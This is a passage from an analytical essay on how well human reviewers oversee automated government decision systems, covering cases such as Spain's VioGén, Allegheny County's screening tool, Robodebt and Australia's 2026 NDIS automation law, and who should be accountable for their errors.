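Spain's VioGén system helps police decide how much protection to give a woman who has reported violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software rates the risk of further violence. The officer can raise the rating but not lower it. Officers accept the software's rating in about 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2024 investigation by the *New York Times*. The newspaper also cited a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at low or negligible risk.

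VioGén allocates protection instead of penalties, so the most serious error is a missed danger. Those 55 deaths show that a low rating can be fatally wrong, but not how often, because the system has assessed hundreds of thousands of cases. It is also unknown how many of the 55 ratings a more sceptical officer would have raised.

The low override rates may also hide some human judgement. In both systems, an official entered the answers that the software used to calculate its result. A counsellor who thought a man needed training could record his answers in a way that produced a better profile, and this would not appear in the statistics as an override. Jorna and Wagenaar found similar hidden discretion in Dutch agencies.

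### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Four reviewers check them all:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Catches a fifth of the errors | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
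| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The random reviewer has the same override rate as the perfect one, but lets through 90 errors and adds 90 new ones. An agency that set its staff a 10 per cent override target could not tell the two apart by their rates. A low rate is just as ambiguous. If the software improved and made only 20 mistakes, a perfect reviewer would override 2 per cent of its recommendations, the same share as the reviewer who misses four out of five of the current software's errors.

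The rate depends on three things. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The override rate R is then

R = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

An agency usually knows only R, the share of recommendations its staff change. If it can also estimate e, the share that are wrong, it can calculate a maximum for c, the share of errors corrected, by dividing R by e. If 10 per cent of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58 per cent of them corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the errors. If only 1 per cent were wrong, they may have corrected up to 58 per cent. Whether Panoptykon's figure looks terrible or tolerable therefore depends on the assumed error rate. A "wrong" profile is also hard to define, since the categories had no clear equivalent outside the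 system.

The same caution applies to high rates. Australian officers rejected 27 per cent of the reports they investigated in the Penalty Zone, but that figure does not show how many of the reports they accepted were also mistaken. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected reports.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

An accident in Pennsylvania made it possible to compare how officials treated right and wrong scores in real cases. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the screeners on its child-protection hotline a tool that scored the risk to the children in each call from 1 to 20. Screeners decided which calls to "screen in", or send to a social worker for investigation. The tool flagged a case if it rated a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or more, and a screener needed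 a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of information about a family's history, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

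| Cases, by what the screen showed | Share screened in |
|---|---:|
| All flagged cases | 66% |
| Cases flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when it should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Screeners took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58 per cent of the cases that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. But they still closed about a third of the cases it flagged, even though they had to ask a supervisor, and they did so more often when the flag was a mistake. They were even better at spotting danger that the tool had underestimated. Social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases in the same range, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to send the underestimated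 cases on.

The table also shows that screeners still sent 57 per cent of the mistakenly flagged cases for investigation, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. In their follow-up study, which used more robust statistical methods, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval. They also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the screeners' decisions than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

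The screeners may not have realised that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing history was still visible, so they may have reached their own view from better evidence. That makes the result less surprising, and it means an agency that wanted the same result would have to give its reviewers similar evidence. The officer in the opening example had no such evidence and worked from the same wrong filing date as the company registry's software.

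De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the result. The screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived, and the tool showed them only a score, with no summary that might have discouraged them from looking at the records. The benefit of experience may fade as people who have always worked with a score replace these screeners. The researchers could not test any of these explanations because they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions.

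### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to preserve reviewers' independent judgment is to have them reach a decision before they see the software's recommendation. Douglas County in Colorado did this when it introduced a similar child-protection score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use the score. Those teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view before they looked at the score.

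The score changed only two decisions, both times when a team had intended to close a report and reconsidered after seeing a high score. Otherwise, teams treated a score that matched their view as confirmation, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Teams dismissed middling scores as uninformative. When a score contradicted their view, they usually discounted it, arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old records or lacked information about the family's present situation.

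The caseworkers were sometimes right to reject the score, because the tool did not use the current report at all. But a team that always finds a reason to reject contrary advice gains nothing from the software, even when the software is more accurate than the team. Deciding before seeing the score may therefore protect people against bad scores but also lead teams to ignore good ones. The study cannot establish that deciding first caused the teams to reject contrary scores, because no team saw the score at the start. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were filming them.

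Laboratory evidence on having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation is mixed, according to Fogliato and colleagues. In one experiment they cite, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that introduced such techniques might have to persuade its staff to keep using them.

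The larger burden is time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. At that rate, one person reviewing each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters would have taken about 4,000 hours a week, the work of about 100 full-time employees. Having a whole team review each letter, as the county did with its reports, would have required even more staff.

A less time-consuming version would hide the recommendation in a random 5 per cent of cases, which would take about 200 hours. If officials agreed with the software in 99 per cent of cases when they could see its recommendation and in 70 per cent when they could not, the agency would have good evidence that the recommendation was influencing them. It would still have to investigate whether the official or the software was right when they differed.

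### Written reasons for agreeing

Many systems make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case but not to investigate it, and Polish counsellors feared having to justify changing a profile. An agency could remove this imbalance by requiring a written reason for either choice.

The evidence for this is indirect. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students in a simulated cockpit made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to account for their performance. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this finding important for people whose decisions are highly visible, such as judges. But the students expected to explain themselves to another person, which is different from filling in a box that nobody may read.

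If writing a reason took two minutes, 20,000 cases a week would take about 670 hours, the equivalent of 17 or 18 full-time employees. Officials under pressure would probably start to reuse the same sentence or let a language model write it. The requirement would be more useful if officials had to include a fact that was not in the recommendation, such as something the person said on the phone, and if a supervisor compared some of the reasons with the files. An agency short of staff could require reasons only when a decision would cost somebody a substantial sum.

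### Planting errors to test reviewers

An agency can also measure directly how many mistakes its reviewers catch by mixing cases with known errors into their work. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage and tell screeners whether they spotted them.

Planted errors may keep reviewers alert as well as test them. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of case files, reviewers will become worse at finding errors as software makes fewer of them. But searching an image for a weapon is quite different from judging whether a claimant had a good excuse, so the benefit for officials who impose penalties still needs testing.

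The test would not need to be very large. Suppose an office gives a reviewer 50 planted errors over a year and she catches 10. Her true detection rate is probably between about 11 and 33 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that her review offers little protection. At 12 minutes a case, the test would take 10 hours of her time. Results for a whole office would be far more precise and would give more information about the working conditions that all its reviewers share.

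Somebody also has to prepare convincing test cases and make sure that none leads to a real penalty. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately giving screeners wrong scores about real children would be unethical. An agency should therefore use invented people or closed files, and tell its staff about the tests in advance. Staff who aren't told may reasonably see the tests as a trap, particularly if managers use the results to discipline individuals for workloads the managers set.

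### Lower caseloads

Research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that people rely more on software when tasks are complex or time is short. This fits what Panoptykon found in Polish job centres. It also fits the Allegheny case, where screeners had time to look at the original records and did comparatively well. None of these findings shows how much better reviewers would perform if an agency halved their caseload.

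The cost is easier to estimate, because halving each reviewer's caseload roughly doubles the number of reviewers needed. An agency could avoid hiring more reviewers by penalising fewer people, or by sending only the most serious or uncertain cases for careful review. The second approach depends on the software correctly identifying uncertain cases. Michigan's system treated a missing reply as fraud with no apparent allowance for uncertainty, so it might never have selected those cases.

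More time also helps only if the reviewer has something useful to examine. Investigators in Michigan could not have learned from averaged wages which weeks a person had worked, and New York's reviewers could not have learned from a bus-camera video that the route was in its warning period.

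## Who should answer for errors and how the main proposals differ

Reviewers seldom choose their caseload, the evidence they see or the software they check, so when they let a wrong penalty through, part of the responsibility may belong to someone else. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who that is and what holding them accountable should achieve. Some mainly want an explanation, some want to know whom to blame, and others want the victims to get their money back quickly. These aims are compatible, so a person can support several of the proposals at once.

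### The official who signs

The simplest proposal is that whoever signs a decision should answer for it. That official has formal authority, and the person penalized usually knows the official's name. Officials may also take more care if they expect to explain themselves, as students did in one of the simulated cockpits. If signing has no consequences, an agency can easily get around the law on automated decisions by adding a signature.

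Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger of this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even with little control over the system, and that this protects the technology and its makers. She compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control panel light showed that the system had told a valve to close, but not that the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them.

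Australia's aged-care assessors were in a similar position. Since November 2025 they have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets an older person's level of funding from the data they collect. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, assessors could not override the tool, and some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened were given less support. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The family of a frail man whose support is cut would naturally blame the assessor who visited him, even though the assessor only supplied the data.

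Elish's argument still allows officials to be held accountable for what they controlled, such as whether they read the documents or used an available override. An agency could be required to show, before disciplining a reviewer, that she had the information, time and authority to catch the error. With that condition, the proposal works for carelessness in individual cases. It does little about a fault like Robodebt's, because most of the debts had no reviewer and a conscientious one would have had to apply the same unlawful rule.

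### The agency that uses the system

The agency operating the software decides whether to use it, how many cases each reviewer gets and which records to keep. Green, who doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms, therefore wants the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all before it adopts a system. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that this oversight works. It could adopt the system only if its justification won approval in a democratic review.

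Green thinks that current policies are wrong to assume a reviewer will catch the errors. That assumption makes it easier to adopt flawed software, and the reviewer can then be blamed when it fails. Under Green's proposal, New York's transport authorities would have had to show that employees could find most of the known mistakes in a batch of bus-camera videos. A promise that an employee would watch each video would not have been enough.

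Such evidence is hard to produce in advance, because a reviewer's performance depends on the workload and on software that may change after a few months. Delay can also harm people if the existing process is worse. Decisions made without an algorithm can be flawed too, as when Dutch officials judged students by whether they arrived by car.

An agency should compare a new system with the process it would replace, not with a perfect one. It could run a pilot in which staff check every result before it takes effect, as Spain's labour inspectorate did, and publish how many they reject. It would have to repeat the test after major changes. This might be too much work for a small agency with a simple system, so the amount of evidence required should probably depend on how much a mistake could harm someone.

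It is harder to say who would enforce the requirement. An agency that has to examine itself can delay doing so. Queensland's transport department had not completed an ethical risk assessment of its cameras a year after state policy began to require one. Australia's employment department had no final digital protections framework more than four years after the law requiring it took effect.

Parliament could approve each system, but members have little time to study reviewers' error rates. An auditor or regulator would have more expertise, but would need the power to stop a system as well as criticise it. Courts could instead enforce the duty by treating every penalty as invalid if the agency had not produced the evidence. This would give agencies a strong incentive to comply, and anyone fined could bring a case, but one missing report could undo thousands of correct decisions. Limiting the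 rule to decisions against a person would at least prevent it from disrupting payments that people live on.

### The people who write the rules and the code

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) concerns an earlier stage, when programmers translate policy into software. US agencies usually have to publish a draft of a general rule and consider public comments. Programmers can change policy as much as a new rule does, but nobody outside the agency gets to comment on their changes. Citron reports that programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied treatment to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised.

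Citron proposes treating such code more like a rule. Agencies would publish it, test it on realistic cases and let outsiders comment. The software would keep an audit trail of the rules it applied to each person, and officials hearing an appeal would have to explain in detail why they relied on its output. Citron also advises agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

This proposal is attractive because it lets a reviewer find a mistake before it is repeated in many cases. Each victim of Robodebt had to dispute a separate debt, whereas a reviewer could have rejected income averaging for everyone.

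But few people can read a large program, and agencies change their software often. If every change needed public consultation, urgent repairs would take months. Publishing the rules of a fraud detection system may also help people evade it.

Much of this difficulty disappears if outsiders review the decision rules and a set of worked examples instead of the code. The explanatory memorandum for Australia's 2022 job-seeker law included a suitable example, in which a person misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. If anyone had asked whether an officer could record that failure and keep the payment going, they would have found that the software did not allow it. To tell repairs from policy changes, an agency could run the same thousand closed cases through the old and new versions of the software. If the results differed in ways the repair did not explain, the change would need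 a new review.

Review would not help if the agency already knew about the problem and kept quiet. Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services recognised the flaw in averaging in 2014 without seeing any code. The officials and ministers who chose the rule, or failed to ask about it, were more to blame than the programmers. Citron's proposal would have helped mainly because people who did not work for those officials and ministers would have seen the rule.

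### The supplier

A supplier often understands its software better than the agency does. It may sell the same product to several agencies, so a correction in one place can protect people elsewhere. It can also insure itself against claims. Sharing liability would give it a reason to question a specification that looked unlawful. The settlements in Michigan did not resolve whether a supplier must pay when it builds what the agency ordered.

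Suppliers reply that they don't make the law. A program that averages income correctly will still produce unlawful debts if the agency has ordered averaging. Sharing liability would lead firms to charge every customer for the legal risk, and some small ones might stop bidding for public contracts. It could also give the agency one more party to blame, as in the dispute between the MTA and Hayden AI over New York's mistaken bus-lane tickets.

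A sensible arrangement would keep the victim out of the dispute between the agency and the supplier. A driver with a wrong ticket would claim from the agency, which would then recover the supplier's share. The supplier would pay for errors caused by departing from the specification or concealing a defect, and the agency would pay for those caused by an unlawful rule it had insisted on. The driver would be paid first, even if the agency and supplier then argued for years about who should have tested the map.

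EU law has moved some way towards supplier liability. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, and manufacturers will be liable, without proof of negligence, for defects in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, which is normally what a wrong fine or a stopped benefit causes. Someone who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after a false fraud accusation might have a claim, but would have to link the illness to a defect in the software.

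### Compensation without proof of fault

Finding who is to blame takes time that victims may not have. The state could instead compensate everyone it had wrongly penalised, without asking whether anybody was negligent. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries in this way since 1974. A scheme for penalties might automatically pay a fixed sum whenever an agency or tribunal cancelled a penalty because of an error. The A$1,750 payments in the second Robodebt settlement are somewhat similar, but people had to wait years and bring a class action first.

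The main worry about no-fault compensation is that an agency may treat the payments as a running cost and never explain what went wrong. Taxpayers provide the money, and the official who designed the system may not hear about it. New Zealanders generally gave up the right to sue over injuries covered by their accident compensation scheme. If Robodebt's victims had given up that right, Knox and Mandell could not have gone back to court with the documents that the Royal Commission uncovered.

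A scheme could leave the right to sue intact and deduct what it had already paid from any damages. It could also charge the payments to the budget of the agency that made the error and publish the cause of each one. Whether this would make the agency more careful depends partly on how many errors come to light. Let k be the cost of checking a case, e the share of penalties that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a check catches, d the chance that an error would otherwise come to light later, and C the compensation. Checking every case saves the agency money if

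c × e × d × C > k.

Suppose an agency pays 500 euros in compensation for each wrong penalty that comes to light, 5 per cent of penalties are wrong, and a check costs 6 euros and catches half of the errors. If every error came to light, each check would save the agency an average of 12.50 euros in compensation. If only 40 per cent did, it would save 5 euros, and the agency would be better off not checking. Worse, the agency would gain from making appeals difficult. A compensation scheme therefore needs an outside body that looks for errors itself, for example by re-examining random samples.

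Disputes would also arise over what counts as an error, like the one between Australia's employment department and the Ombudsman over unlawfully cancelled job-seeker payments. Paying people whenever a decision was unlawful would spare staff from guessing what a lawful decision would have been, but some people would receive money for a penalty that a careful officer would also have imposed.

### The responsibility gap

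Proposals to blame someone for a system's errors assume that this person could have roughly predicted what the system would do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias denies this for machines that learn. He argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. Programmers who write explicit rules can do this. But the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning in use depends on what it has encountered, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can reliably predict it, and holding them responsible would be unjust. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

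This does not affect most of the systems discussed here, because they followed fixed rules. People decided that software should average wages, treat silence as fraud or cancel a payment after a third failure, and anyone who knew the rule could have worked out the result by hand. Responsibility was still hard to assign after Robodebt because of Bovens's problem of many hands. Investigators had to establish what each official knew and did. Better records would help with that, but they would not make a learning machine predictable.

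The Dutch risk classification model is a harder case because it learned its weights from past reviews. Staff could not have predicted which parent would get the month's highest score. But they chose to include nationality, to train the model on the results of a harsh procedure, and to make selected parents wait for their money. They could have predicted which groups of parents were likely to suffer from those choices.

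A more general reply to Matthias is that somebody decides to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for taking that risk, as the owner of a dangerous animal does. Matthias's argument still has some force, because taking the risk may have been reasonable, and the person who took it may not deserve blame for a particular result nobody could have foreseen. In such a case, compensation without proof of fault would spare the victim a search for a culprit who may not exist. Such cases may become more common as agencies turn from fixed rules to language models, whose mistakes are harder to anticipate.

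### Australia's disability insurance law

In 2026 Australia's parliament had to choose between some of these ideas. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) spends more than A$50 billion a year on support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In May the government introduced a bill that would, among many other changes, let computers exercise discretion under the scheme. Parliament passed it on 19 August and it received Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

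The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), issued in July, gives the government's account of the provisions. Under its timetable, the part on automation took effect on the seventh day after Royal Assent, 27 August. Section 59B allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. These can include an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. For now the power mainly covers payment claims, of which the agency handles about 660,000 a day. The minister can extend it to other parts of the scheme by an instrument that parliament can disallow.

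This discretion is limited. Before a program may make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists circumstances a computer can detect objectively and specifies the outcome that must always follow. A case that fits none of these circumstances goes to a human. In the memorandum's example, software could approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment if the equipment was on a pre-approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

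The chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for everybody who fits the list, so the computer does not weigh anyone's circumstances. This is the shift from caseworkers to system designers that Bovens and Zouridis described, but with a named official and published rules. Unusual cases could go wrong under this arrangement. From December 2026 people have to submit claims within 90 days instead of two years, unless exceptional circumstances apply, and the memorandum describes the time limit as suitable for automation. If a woman claimed late because she was in intensive care, an instrument that rejects all late claims would reject hers. A better one would send any late claim with an explanation to a person.

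In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said that, as far as they knew, the power to automate discretion was unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted people to make discretionary decisions except where automation clearly benefited the person affected. The government maintains that truly discretionary cases will still go to people. That depends on how well each instrument separates these cases from routine ones, because software can refer a case only for reasons it has been programmed to detect.

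### Who answers under the new law

The Act treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's, much as section 6A treats computer decisions in the job-seeker system as the secretary's. Laws commonly attribute a computer's decisions to a nominated person in this way. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials on drafting laws, says this person is usually the minister, a senior official such as the agency's head, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity.

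But the NDIS law also prevents the chief executive from delegating the power to set up automation. This is a good version of the proposal that the signatory should answer for errors, because this signatory can decide whether and how to use the software. A junior official who only receives its results cannot be made to take the blame for that choice.

The chief executive also cannot delegate the power to replace a computer's wrong decision with a correct one. Brennan and colleagues expected this to cause long delays, because staff who noticed an error could not replace the decision themselves, and the chief executive need not consider every request. They also worried that people might lose internal review, since chief executives normally cannot review their own decisions. Section 59B(6) addresses at least part of this concern by letting the chief executive review a decision that a computer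 made in their name. Existing appeal rights remain, but the law creates no new ones for automated steps that people could not appeal before.

Section 59E requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the software does only what they could lawfully do themselves. The Parliament of Australia memorandum gives legal advice and testing as examples. However, a decision is not invalid just because the chief executive failed to take these steps or the agency failed to tell someone that a computer made it. The government argues that uncertainty about the validity of thousands of daily decisions could disrupt people's support.

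That is a good reason to protect payments, but the rule also protects refusals. A person can still argue in court that a refusal was unlawful on other grounds, but they cannot win merely by showing that nobody tested the program. The duty to test is therefore enforced much more weakly than it would be if a breach made the decision invalid. The chief executive must at least report each year on the kinds of automated decisions that turned out to be wrong, so parliament can ask about them.

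Some safeguards came in during the debate. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the lower house added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Seven days is enough time to read an instrument but hardly enough to test it on unusual cases, and, unlike Citron's proposal, the duty doesn't require anyone to respond to comments.

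The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's many amendments, which include safeguards for people with debts to the scheme. The agency must now tell them why they owe money, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

### The private member's bill and the government's framework

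On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would cover the whole federal government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's aims as transparency about where agencies use automation, compulsory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) gives further details, but its summary is machine-written and may contain errors.

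| | NDIS amendment Act | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since August 2026 | Before parliament |
| Covers | The disability insurance scheme | Significant automated decisions across federal agencies |
| Discretion | Software may apply outcomes fixed in advance | Generally not automated, with exceptions |
| Before automation starts | Reasonable steps to ensure lawful results | Risk assessment |
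| Correcting a wrong result | The chief executive, or an ordinary review | Human override for high-risk uses, or a review |
| Outside scrutiny | Published procedures and an annual report | A public register and audits by the Ombudsman |

The bill comes closer than the Act to what Green wants, because agencies would have to assess a system before using it and an outside body could audit them. It doesn't appear to require public approval, or evidence that the human overseers catch errors. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney (2026) promises only minimal compliance requirements in proportion to the risk. This answers the objection about cost but gives a lot of discretion to whoever classifies the risks.

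OPAX records no stage after the day the bill was introduced. Without government support, it has little chance of becoming law.

The government has not yet turned its own plans into law. It accepted the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations for a legal framework and a body to monitor automation, and consulted on a framework in late 2024. In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, as iTnews reported. The announcement, quoted in techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026), refers to "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions but does not specify who would enforce that standard. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney complains that the government has still implemented neither recommendation.

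A general framework would need to make safeguards consistent across many existing laws. By 2024, federal laws contained 46 provisions letting computers make decisions, with few consistent safeguards, according to Brennan and colleagues. When the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with such powers, only four disclosed using them. Parliament has now added the NDIS provisions, which go further than most by covering discretionary decisions, without first agreeing on rules for all such powers.
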